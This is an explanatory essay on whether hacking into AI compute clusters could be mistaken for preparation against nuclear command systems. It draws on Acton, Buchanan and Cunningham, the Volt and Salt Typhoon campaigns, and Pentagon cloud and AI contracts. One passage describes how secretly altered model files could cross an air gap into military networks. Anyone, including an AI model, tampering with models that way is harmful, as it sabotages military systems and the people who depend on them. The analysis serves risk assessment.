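# Could cyber intrusions into AI compute be mistaken for preparation against nuclear command systems?

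## Nuclear command networks, AI clusters and the question of misreading

Leaders of every nuclear-armed state rely on sensors, networks, procedures and people to detect an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Much of it now runs on computers, and nuclear strategy analysts have long worried that defenders could mistake foreign espionage inside those computers for the first stage of an attack.

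The same worry may apply to a newer kind of target, the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Rival states have good reasons to break into these centers, and armed forces and nuclear weapons laboratories have started to use AI from the companies that depend on them. A defender who found an intruder there would probably suspect theft, but might instead conclude that an adversary was preparing to paralyze the country's nuclear forces. Public records contain no case of this mistake involving an AI data center, so any assessment of the risk has to rely on reasoning about how the mistake could happen and on evidence from similar situations.

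### What NC3 does

Most public descriptions of NC3 concern the American system. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to it. Staff monitor the situation, plan for the use of nuclear weapons, support the president and advisers while they decide, transmit and carry out orders ("force direction"), and keep weapons and crews ready ("force management").

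A missile attack would activate most of the nuclear command network within minutes. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than half an hour. Infrared satellites would detect the launch, and ground radars would track the missile in mid-flight. Warning staff would compare the satellite and radar data because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles. The president would then confer with advisers. If the president ordered a strike, command posts would send coded messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

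A state needs its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on an adversary believing that the victim of an attack could still hit back, and surviving missiles are of no use to a president who cannot find out what has happened or cannot reach the crews. Disabling NC3 for long enough might therefore achieve much of what destroying the missiles would. Either attack is a disabling strike, meaning one that aims to destroy or paralyze a state's nuclear forces, or its control over them, before it can retaliate. American planners guard against this with spare command posts, some of them aircraft, and with planes that relay orders to submarines. The Congressional Research Service reports that defense officials have said an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory.

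NC3 has to meet what the Pentagon calls an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and nobody must ever be able to launch without one. An intruder could in principle block a genuine order or weaken the safeguards against a false one. Hays (2026) warns in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that replacing analog components with digital ones brings new cyber weaknesses along with gains in speed and resilience.

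The boundary of the nuclear command system is also unclear. By one estimate it comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and it grew piecemeal over some seventy years. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a "staggering number" of other military networks and sensors feed into it or could do so. He thinks that even the most comprehensive official descriptions miss this. A defender who finds an intruder in one of those outlying networks has to decide whether the intrusion involves nuclear command at all.

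### AI clusters and why a rival would break into one

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized chips, linked together and equipped with storage and management software so that they can be used as one machine. "AI compute" is the general term for such capacity. Developers use clusters to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. When the trained model runs, the chips use the finished weights to respond to users' requests.

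One reason for a rival state to break into an AI cluster is to avoid the great expense of training a leading model. A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own chips. Jacob Wentz describes this motive in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The United States leads in computing infrastructure, so a country that lags behind can speed up its own work by stealing unreleased weights and training data. Design details and training methods are also valuable, and Wentz notes that OpenAI has reported breaches aimed at them. Theft of this kind is cyber espionage, which means breaking into a computer system to collect data without damaging it.

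A rival might also want to slow a project down. Training can take weeks or months and keeps thousands of chips working in step, so an intruder who corrupted the data or caused repeated faults could waste much time and money. This would be a cyberattack, an operation that disrupts, corrupts or destroys data or systems. Clusters that run finished models are also tempting targets for cyberattacks. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centers as increasingly lucrative targets for espionage and sabotage because AI systems now help manage work that vital national functions depend on.

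Military use adds another motive. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the situation to the Cold War, when each side kept lists of the other's aircraft, airfields, missile silos and supporting facilities. Data centers that train or run military AI could plausibly join such lists, and an adversary could attack them through cyber operations or the supply chain as well as with bombs. The supply chain is already a practical concern because AI data centers depend on some components made in China, which gives an adversary an ongoing opportunity to tamper with them, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

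### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

Inadvertent escalation results from actions that nobody meant to be escalatory. Suppose that in a conventional war one navy hunts every enemy submarine it can find, to protect its own ships. Some of those submarines carry the enemy's nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders see their means of retaliation shrinking and put their remaining nuclear forces on alert, which makes the war more dangerous even though the admirals who ordered the hunt had no nuclear purpose.

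Definitions of inadvertent escalation vary. Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, limits the term to nuclear use that grows out of the normal conduct of an intense conventional war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), applies it to any escalation that results from military operations or threats not intended to escalate, including steps well short of nuclear use. Acton's definition suits AI clusters better, since a spy might well break into one in peacetime.

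This sort of accident is more likely when nuclear and non-nuclear activities depend on the same systems, a condition called entanglement. Interference with one activity can then affect the other or appear to threaten it. Some American radars that watch for nuclear missiles, for example, also serve missile defense. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack such a radar to help its non-nuclear missiles get through. The attack would also leave the United States partly blind to a nuclear launch, and American officials could not be sure which effect the enemy intended.

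In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) used early-warning systems as the main example of the danger, arguing that China or Russia would have strong incentives to strike them in a conventional war with the United States. The danger exists on both sides, as a policy brief from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018) found that all three countries use at least some command and warning systems for both nuclear and non-nuclear operations.

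### From an intrusion to a nuclear risk

For a break-in at an AI cluster to raise the risk of nuclear war through a misreading, several things have to happen in order:

1. Intruders working for a foreign state get into the cluster.
2. The defenders detect them.
3. The defenders, or the officials they inform, connect the intrusion with military or nuclear systems.
4. Those officials infer attack preparation, that is, work inside a network to make a later cyberattack possible.
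5. National leaders come to fear that a disabling strike is imminent.
6. The leaders respond in a way that raises the risk of nuclear use.

Short of a launch, Acton mentions that a frightened government might make nuclear threats or disperse its mobile missiles, either of which could make nuclear use more likely later. The most extreme responses would be a limited nuclear strike to terrify the opponent into backing down, or an attempt to disarm the opponent first.

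Such a sequence can stop at the company that was breached. OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023, judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no ties to a foreign government, and chose not to notify the authorities. IAPS uses the case to argue for mandatory reporting. It also means that company staff with no responsibility for nuclear warning may decide whether the authorities learn of an intrusion.

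The whole chain is less likely than any single step in it, unless all the other steps are certain. Its probability is the chance of an intrusion, times the chance of detection given an intrusion, times the chance that officials see a military or nuclear connection given detection, and so on through the remaining steps. Nobody has measured these chances, so the following figures only illustrate the arithmetic. If an intrusion has taken place and each of the five later steps has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before it, the chance of reaching the end is about 3 percent. If each step has a 10 percent chance, the chance of reaching the end falls to 1 in 100,000.

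Multiplying these probabilities can give a misleadingly small result, though, because the steps are not independent. A military crisis could raise several of the probabilities together, since officials who already expect an attack will more readily see a nuclear connection, and their leaders will more readily fear the worst. The overall risk also grows with the number of intrusions, so a year with few intrusions and no crisis is a poor guide to a worse year. If a thousand separate intrusions each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them went through every step would be about 1 percent.

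Acton calls a milder variant of the fear in the fifth step misinterpreted warning. The United States has a large and well-protected arsenal, and its leaders do not currently expect anyone to disarm it completely. But if they wrongly concluded during a war with Russia that their early-warning system was under cyberattack, they might reason that Moscow wanted to weaken American missile defenses before launching nuclear weapons. They would then be reacting to an expected nuclear attack without expecting to lose their own forces.

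### Where the question comes from

Schneider traces official American concern about hackers and nuclear weapons to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film led President Ronald Reagan to order the Defense Department's first study of its cyber vulnerabilities. Acton's two papers shaped much of the current concern, including the argument that a government might mistake espionage in its nuclear networks for an attack. Schneider, however, complains that much of the literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber operations can do and how nuclear decision-makers would react, and notes that empirical work on past crises has found little sign that cyber operations made them more violent.

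The other source is a debate about rivalry over AI itself. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticizes this proposal. The debate does cover escalation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), for instance, discusses how escalatory an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure would be, and suggests that this will depend on how integral AI is to that adversary's military capabilities. But that discussion concerns real attacks, not spying that defenders mistake for an attack.

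Schneider's account of nuclear networks comes fairly close to describing AI clusters. As armed forces move their data to the cloud, large database centers hold "entire inventories of nuclear knowledge", which machine learning helps sort. Schneider expects the danger of inadvertent nuclear use to be greatest where a network has a few big hubs that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. However, these are military intelligence hubs, and a commercial cluster resembles them only as far as it does the same work.

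Wentz's CSIS commentary, written after the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, makes the explicit connection between the two bodies of work. It examines the growing partnership between AI companies and the US national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which maintain the American nuclear stockpile. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but much of the AI work takes place in less restricted computing environments nearby. Wentz argues that an intruder seeking only commercial AI secrets in those environments could plausibly be mistaken for someone scouting nuclear systems, and that a government that would otherwise have responded mildly, or not at all, might then retaliate. The risk of retaliation could also make some adversaries more cautious about breaking in.

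Wentz's short policy commentary offers the misreading as a possibility without citing a case. It also concerns laboratories that design and maintain warheads, rather than the systems that would command them in a war. Wentz warns that leaders might retaliate for a serious provocation, but does not suggest that they would fear an imminent disabling strike. Extending the argument to that fear, or to a commercial cluster with no weapons laboratory attached, requires inference from Acton's work on nuclear networks and from what the AI debate has established about why states would want to get inside a cluster.

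## Why spying and preparing an attack look alike from inside a network

A spy and a saboteur do much the same things for most of their time inside a computer network. Both have to get in, gain an administrator's permissions, learn how the network is organized and keep a way back in. Their behavior differs mainly at the end, when the spy copies data and the saboteur corrupts or deletes it. Defenders who find an intruder before then have seen only the steps that espionage and attack share.

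Acton bases the concern about nuclear command networks on this overlap between spying and preparing an attack, and uses drones to show why the problem is worse in computer networks than elsewhere. Some drones can both film a target and fire at it, so flying one over an adversary's missile bases could cause alarm. But a state that only wanted to watch would have an obvious reason to send an unarmed drone. A state that breaks into a network to spy has no equally clear way to show that it can't also attack.

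### What an implant reveals

An implant is software that an intruder leaves in a system. Analysts have to take it apart to learn whether it can only copy data or can also do damage, and this can be slow. In a fast-moving crisis, leaders may have to decide before the analysts finish.

Even if analysts established within a day that an implant can only copy files, they would not know what the intruders want the access for. Until the defenders find and repair the weakness in the network that let the implant in, the same people could use it to bring in something destructive.

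A state may also place malicious software in an adversary's network in peacetime and leave it inactive in case of war. Defenders who find it have to judge its purpose, and work out who put it there, without any damage to examine.

A frightened government might suspect a cyberattack even when nobody has broken in, because a well-designed attack can look like an ordinary malfunction. Acton suggests that if an aging component failed in a nuclear command system during a crisis, the system's operators might be tempted to blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

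Nuclear-armed states also have a defensive reason to spy on each other's nuclear forces. It is strongest in a crisis, when each government wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch. Spying on a command network might answer that question better than satellites, since no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously. A government might therefore spy more purely to reassure itself, when its adversary is most likely to react badly to discovering the spying.

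### When defenders know that it is espionage

Defenders who correctly identify an intruder as a spy may still have reason to fear an attack, partly because the adversary could use the stolen data to plan one. Knowing where mobile missile launchers are, for example, would help an adversary destroy them.

Acton's other concern is that when a state catches a spy in its command network, it learns for certain that some of its defenses have failed. Its leaders might then fear that an attack on their nuclear forces is imminent, even if they have not misread the intrusion. By contrast, a state that hides its missile launchers under camouflage nets generally cannot find out whether the nets have fooled the enemy's satellites unless the enemy successfully attacks the launchers.

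These arguments rest on how the technology works and on what a frightened government might reasonably think, not on a recorded case. Acton also describes two other ways a false alarm could start, in which malware spreads by accident or a government blames the wrong state.

### Why strong cyberattacks need long preparation

The most damaging cyberattacks begin with months or years of quiet work, so an intruder who has stayed quietly in a network for months could be spying or preparing an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) explains this by comparing cyberattacks with conventional weapons. A state can design, build and test a missile at home and then use it against many different targets. A powerful cyberattack has to fit one particular network, including its software, its settings and the likely reactions of the people who run it. Attackers can learn much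 of this only from inside, so they do part of the work of building the weapon on the victim's own computers. American military writing calls this kind of attack preparation "operational preparation of the environment". A Pentagon definition from 2010 covers both the search for weaknesses and steps to secure future access.

Stuxnet is the best-known example. Reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, it damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing operators falsely reassuring readings. The security company Kaspersky found that the attack code had a forerunner that spied extensively on Iranian targets. Stuxnet's creators used what they had learned to tailor the attack so closely to the Iranian centrifuges that it would have been useless against North Korean ones.

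Long reconnaissance also came before the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, which blacked out many homes. A detailed review judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their capacity for long-term reconnaissance, more than their tools or expertise. They had learned the target systems well enough to strike several sites in a coordinated sequence.

Some attacks need no preparation inside the target's network. In 2012 Iranian hackers hit American banks with denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic from outside. The attacks did little harm. So the exceptions are mostly attacks that would not frighten a government much.

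Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that almost every operation against a nuclear command network would likewise need custom engineering and a great deal of intelligence about the target. Lindsay adds that gaining remote access to such a network and controlling it covertly would be hard. These difficulties make a successful attack less likely, but they also mean that a state that wanted the option would have to start preparing years ahead, in peacetime, and that its preparation would look like spying.

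### Why an intruder cannot easily offer reassurance

If its intrusion were discovered, a government that wanted to say it was only spying would have to admit to the break-in. A useful explanation would also reveal which systems its hackers had entered and why, and the defenders could use that information to throw them out. An intrusion loses much of its value as soon as the victim learns of it. Lindsay contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which a state has to reveal if they are to deter anyone.

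The defenders would also have little reason to believe the explanation. Hackers can later use access they obtained for espionage to carry out an attack, and the victim may not be able to detect the change. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the 2015 operation in Ukraine began as espionage and later turned into an attack. If so, the hackers could have truthfully said in the early months that they were only spying, then attacked without a new break-in.

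Technical evidence provides hints about an intruder's intent, but each has more than one explanation. An intruder who broke in during a crisis may want to influence the outcome, or may only want to follow events. More frequent communication between an implant and its controllers can precede an attack, but it also occurs in routine intelligence collection. If defenders discover an intrusion easily, the hackers may not have taken the time to hide because they meant to act at once, or they may have been careless. Small test attacks would be stronger evidence of a planned attack, but a prudent attacker might never carry one out where the victim could see it.

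### Four possible outcomes after a discovery

Buchanan and Cunningham imagine a crisis between the United States and China, perhaps set off by a collision between two military aircraft. Each side's defenders expect trouble and search their networks harder, so they are more likely to find intruders who have been there for years. Leaders then have to decide how to respond to the intruders and the collision at the same time.

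Two of the possible outcomes involve the use of force, meaning either a cyberattack or a conventional one:

- Inadvertent escalation: leaders see the intrusion as a serious threat and use force because of it, for instance to make use of a military system before the intruder can disable it.
- Deliberate escalation: leaders could tolerate the intrusion, but they have other reasons to fight, such as a wish to show resolve, and the discovery adds to them.

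In the other two, leaders hold back:

- Bluster: leaders accept that the intruder may be preparing a cyberattack, but expect it to do too little damage to justify force.
- Countervailing incentives: leaders take the threat seriously but have stronger reasons for restraint. The dispute may not be worth a war, they may expect to lose one, or they may be unsure who broke in.

The main danger of mistaking spying for attack preparation is inadvertent escalation, although leaders could also escalate inadvertently after identifying attack preparation correctly. Several pressures would push them toward the worst interpretation. They might fear that their forces would fight less well if they waited, and the crisis would already have persuaded them that the adversary was hostile. Surprise can turn to anger, which tends to make people take more risks. The technicians who regard such intrusions as routine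 may also be absent when senior officials decide.

All four outcomes are hypotheses. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the United States had not been in a military crisis with China or Russia since those countries acquired cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. Their analysis also covers only cyber and conventional force, not nuclear use.

### American and Chinese thinking

Buchanan and Cunningham had no crisis to study, so they looked at what officials and military writers on each side had said and done. American officials have been suspicious of foreign spies in their networks for decades. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks in a case that became known as Moonlight Maze. Richard Clarke, a senior White House security official, called the intrusions "cyberwar reconnaissance", and the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told congressional committees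 that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. The government responded more mildly than this language suggests, by hacking into Russian computers to gather more intelligence.

The US government has also recognized that its own operations might provoke a reaction. President Barack Obama's secret 2012 directive required presidential approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences. Buchanan and Cunningham read this as covering intelligence collection as well as attacks. President Donald Trump gave military commanders more freedom in 2018. By then they were more confident that they could identify intruders and manage escalation, though no crisis with a major rival had tested that confidence.

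The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, says that surveillance and attack in computer networks are essentially the same in principle, so an operator could switch from one to the other by pressing a key. It also says that network reconnaissance is unlikely to set off a crisis or a war, but does not reconcile the two claims. Buchanan and Cunningham found no Chinese military text warning that an adversary might mistake Chinese spying for attack preparation.

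This silence could mean that Chinese strategists have considered the danger and think it small. Some Chinese scholars do take that view, including Liu Yangyue of the National University of Defense Technology, who argues that states do not automatically assume the worst when they suffer cyberattacks. Buchanan and Cunningham think it more likely that the Chinese military had not given the danger much thought, which would make China both more likely to misread American spying and less careful about its own. Their Chinese sources were few and often old, and they accept that the evidence could also support the view that cyber capabilities add no special risk. They conclude only that nobody can rule out the risk.

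### Two Chinese campaigns, two American judgments

Investigators do sometimes reach a judgment about what an intruder intends. American agencies have publicly explained why they judged that the hackers known as Volt Typhoon were preparing attacks and that those known as Salt Typhoon were spying. They attribute both campaigns to China.

When Microsoft and the American government first exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023, Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the group was developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Until then the group had typically focused on espionage, as Lostri noted on the website Lawfare. By February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several partners had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt essential services. Their advisory,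 *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, gives their reasons.

Part of the case rested on the hackers' choice of victims. They had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, some of them small, on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with major US bases. General Timothy Haugh, then director of the NSA, said such networks had "no intelligence value", according to The Washington Times (2024).

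The hackers' behavior supported the same conclusion. After getting in, they did little except study the network and repeatedly steal account credentials to maintain their access. They kept access to some networks for at least five years. They also tried to move from office computers to the systems that control physical equipment. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have moved to a second one.

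The agencies had information that no single victim could have collected. Joyce (2024), a former NSA director of cybersecurity, told Congress in *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure Posed by Cyberattacks* that the government had uncovered the campaign by combining foreign intelligence with data from large technology companies. The public does not know what that intelligence contained. If it included evidence of Chinese plans, it may have mattered more than all the published clues.

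Salt Typhoon's hackers broke into telephone and internet companies, and the data they took was the evidence of espionage. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA described a broad espionage campaign in which the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information related to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. In NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries described overlapping activity and explained that data from telephone companies, hotels and transport firms could help Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world.

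The intrusion is called espionage because of what the hackers have done with their access so far. They altered routers to keep long-term access, and the 13 countries listed military infrastructure among the targets. A telephone network is also an obvious thing to disable in a war. If the hackers had been discovered before they stole anything, their presence in equipment that carries a country's communications could have looked much like preparation for an attack.

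### Later evidence on Volt Typhoon

The contrast between the campaigns has become less clear since 2024. Researchers at the security company Dragos found that Volt Typhoon was also stealing sensor and operational data from utilities during 2025 (The Record, *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). Dragos thinks this data would help the hackers plan precise attacks. Data theft, which pointed to espionage at the telephone companies, may therefore be part of preparing an attack at a utility.

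The group's targets have also become harder to interpret. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a three-year operation against government and defense networks as well as critical infrastructure. Sources said it had also affected facilities of the Energy Department, whose many responsibilities include the nuclear weapons laboratories. Government and defense networks hold plenty that a spy would want, so Haugh's argument about intelligence value does not apply to them. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had infiltrated hundreds of infrastructure networks through its rapidly changing set of hijacked devices.

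Even specialists who accept the US assessment of Volt Typhoon describe it as both spying and preparation for an attack. In *Major Cyber Incident*, Bamber and Shelley (2026) call it a long-running espionage campaign and, in the same sentence, report the assessment that it was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. China denies any involvement, and no attack has followed that would confirm the US assessment.

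### Which clues help, and how long they take

The choice of victims is probably the most useful clue to an intruder's intent, but it works best when investigators can compare many intrusions. An intruder in one small water company might be a criminal, or a spy who wants to use its network to reach another target. Intrusions into water, power and transport networks around American bases form a pattern that is hard to explain as espionage. The staff of a single company cannot see that pattern, so they depend on a government or a large security firm to identify it.

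Movement toward control systems is also strong evidence of preparation for an attack, because those systems are usually more useful to a saboteur than to a spy. Defenders could notice it in a single network, but only if they have kept good records and the intruder has already gone that far. Volt Typhoon's hackers posed as legitimate users and deleted some of the logs that would have shown what they had done.

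The theft of data with clear intelligence value points to espionage, and investigators can often establish it early. According to Haugh, they can use current defenses to determine how much data left a network and where it went. The absence of theft is much weaker evidence of attack preparation, since defenders may have caught a spy before any data was taken. Long-term access does little to distinguish the two, because Volt Typhoon, which has been linked to attack preparation, and Salt Typhoon, which has been linked to espionage, both sought it.

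The public judgment on Volt Typhoon took nine months to go from Microsoft's moderate confidence to the agencies' high confidence, and the hackers had been active since at least mid-2021. Officials may have made up their minds privately much sooner, but in July 2025 a senior CISA official said analysts were still working out what the hackers ultimately wanted to achieve, whether to stop a few cranes at one port or to shut down every port, according to CyberScoop's *Feds still trying to crack Volt Typhoon hackers’ intentions, goals*. Leaders in a military crisis might have only days, or less, to judge what an intruder intends.

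The choice of target, which is the best clue to an intruder's purpose, would not help if the intruder were in a nuclear command network. A water company's computers contain little that a foreign intelligence service would want, which is why an intruder there looked so much like a saboteur. A nuclear command network, as Lindsay points out, is valuable to spies in peacetime and to attackers in war, so an intrusion there would fit either explanation. Theft would not settle the question either, because data on the position and readiness of nuclear forces would be useful both to a government that feared an attack and to one planning an attack.

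## What AI compute shares with military and nuclear systems

A defender who finds an intrusion in an AI cluster has little reason to think of nuclear weapons unless the cluster is connected to the armed forces. In the United States, there are many such connections. The Pentagon rents computing from the companies that host the leading AI developers, runs those developers' models on secret networks, and has offered land on its bases for commercial data centers. Most of this serves general military work. The closest links to nuclear weapons are through the sites that design and build warheads, and through ordinary military networks that feed information to nuclear commanders. No public document about these programs describes a network path from a commercial AI cluster into a nuclear command system.

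### Shared suppliers and shared networks

Two customers of the same cloud company may share very little infrastructure. Amazon rents computers to the general public and runs separate groups of data centers, called regions, for American secret and top secret work. Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell similar classified services. The companies describe these systems as air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. A hacker who took over an account in Amazon's commercial cloud could not use it to log in to the secret region.

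Less sensitive government work often relies on logical separation, in which customers share equipment and software keeps their data apart. This separation is only as secure as the control plane, the layer from which a cloud's administrators create accounts, set permissions and start or stop machines. An intruder who took over the control plane could reach many customers at once.

An air gap does not stop every attack, because software still has to cross it. Programmers usually write updates on ordinary company networks, and staff then check them and copy them to the isolated system. A trained AI model can arrive in much the same way, as a set of files. If an intruder secretly altered those files in the developer's cluster, the altered model could end up on a secret network that the intruder never entered. Investigators think that the sabotage software Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuge controls,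 which had no direct internet connection, on removable drives.

An altered model on an isolated network has no easy way to send data back, so isolation does more to rule out spying on a classified system through an AI cluster than to rule out sabotage. A technician asked whether an intruder in the commercial cluster could harm the military copy of a model might have to answer that the intruder could not do so directly, but possibly could through the next delivery of the model.

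### Military cloud contracts

The Pentagon buys much of its commercial cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle share the contract, which is worth up to $9 billion and runs to 2028, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. All four companies also supply computing to leading AI developers or train leading models themselves. The contract covers every level of classification, as the Department of the Navy (2026) explained when it opened its own cloud purchasing to all four. The Navy expected "private infrastructures and dedicated connections" to reduce the risk of network disruptions.

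The Pentagon is planning a larger successor, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026), from the Pentagon's information systems agency, DISA, divides it into three contracts. The first is for hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. The others will admit software firms, smaller cloud providers and start-ups, which could in time include companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. DISA asked for offers on the first contract in September 2026, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years.

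The successor would put more of the Pentagon's cloud under common management. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes its requirements, which include central tools for applying security policies, checking compliance and creating user accounts automatically. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told senators in March 2026 that the marketplace would include "multi-cloud management" (MeriTalk, *DOD CIO Says JWCC Next Will Improve Cloud Oversight*). Tools that administer several companies' clouds would be a valuable target, because one break-in might expose all of those clouds.

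A single control plane would not necessarily govern both unclassified and top secret machines, because the Pentagon normally keeps them on separate networks and checks whatever passes between them. The phrase "encryption and logical separation" in the requirements does not by itself show which customers would share equipment. On the public evidence, the cloud contracts give AI developers and the armed forces the same suppliers, and may give different military users a common management system, but they do not show that a commercial AI cluster shares a network with classified military work.

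The contract summaries do not list any nuclear system among the users. Under the contracts, service will extend "from the strategic level to the tactical edge". "Strategic" almost certainly refers here to senior headquarters, as opposed to units in the field, although soldiers often use the word to mean nuclear.

### Frontier models on military networks

The most widespread military use of commercial AI is on GenAI.mil, an unclassified service that the Pentagon introduced in December 2025. It offers versions of Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mostly for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026 about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the service, half a million of them nearly every day.

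GenAI.mil has few connections to other military software. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that it could not work inside an email inbox and had no interface for other programs to use. An intruder might learn a lot from what a million people typed into such a service, but would find few routes into the systems those people work on.

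Secret networks are a more serious matter. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. (The War Department is the Trump administration's second name for the Defense Department.) Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more restricted material. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference audience in September that frontier models would also spread to the top secret network and to special access programs, which limit even more tightly who may know of them.

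The announcement described the purpose as "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and administration. It did not mention nuclear weapons, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that the military had not made clear how it would use the tools. Mazol did not name any special access program either. Since nuclear programs are among the most secret, these omissions are only weak evidence that the models have no nuclear use.

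A model on a secret network is normally a copy, running on separate computers from the cluster that trained it. An intruder in OpenAI's training cluster would have reached the source of the military's next model, but not the military's network. Vincent notes that suppliers and deployment methods differ between security levels, but the companies and the Pentagon have published little about how they deliver models and updates. The chance of a tampered model reaching the military's network depends on those details.

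The list of relevant clusters can also change quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, and called this a mistake. After a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by September 2026 it had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to other companies. An intrusion at Anthropic would therefore have had much less military significance in October than in January, and an official using the previous year's list of suppliers would have misjudged both Anthropic and its replacements.

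### Data centers on military bases

The Air Force and the Army have offered companies land on their bases for large data centers. In October 2025 the Air Force offered sites at five bases. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, private companies would own and run the data centers, mainly for commercial customers, and the Air Force did not require or guarantee any military use. It hoped to move the base fence so that data center staff could come and go separately. Where that was not feasible, staff would have to meet base security requirements. A data center on these terms could stand on Air Force land without any connection to Air Force computers.

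Electricity could tie a data center more closely to a base. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force wants first claim on the power during a grid outage. The base might then rely on the data center's generators in an emergency, and an intruder who reached the generator controls would have access to equipment the base needed.

Some of these plans have already failed. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reports that no company offered to build at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee.

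Clear Space Force Station in Alaska, the proposed site closest to a nuclear function, is a plain case of entanglement. In April 2026 the Air Force offered about 4,700 acres there and at two other Alaskan bases for AI data centers, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. Clear's commander told KUAC (2021) that the station's main missions were missile warning, missile defense and tracking objects in space. Its new long-range radar entered service in December 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance*.

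Nobody has shown that a data center at Clear would share a network with the radar. Under the terms quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom With New Data Center Push* (2026), developers cannot count on the government as a customer in their proposals, although it could buy computing later. The Alaskan data centers were still proposals in September 2026, when Herbert (2026) described them in *Forget jets and helicopters*. If a company does build at Clear, a break-in at the data center could look alarming because the radar is nearby, even if the two are not connected.

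The U.S. Army may mix commercial and military computing more closely. It announced in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) that it had chosen the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate a project at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army would receive computing power in return for the land, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese-language article that draws on the *Financial Times*. The Army's long-term idea is a campus that combines commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data. The Fort Bliss project is due to start operating in the 2027 fiscal year.

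*Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army invited proposals for data centers on nine more bases, with a deadline in January 2027. The Army gave up its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, so a data center on its land is less likely to be near nuclear systems than one on an Air Force base.

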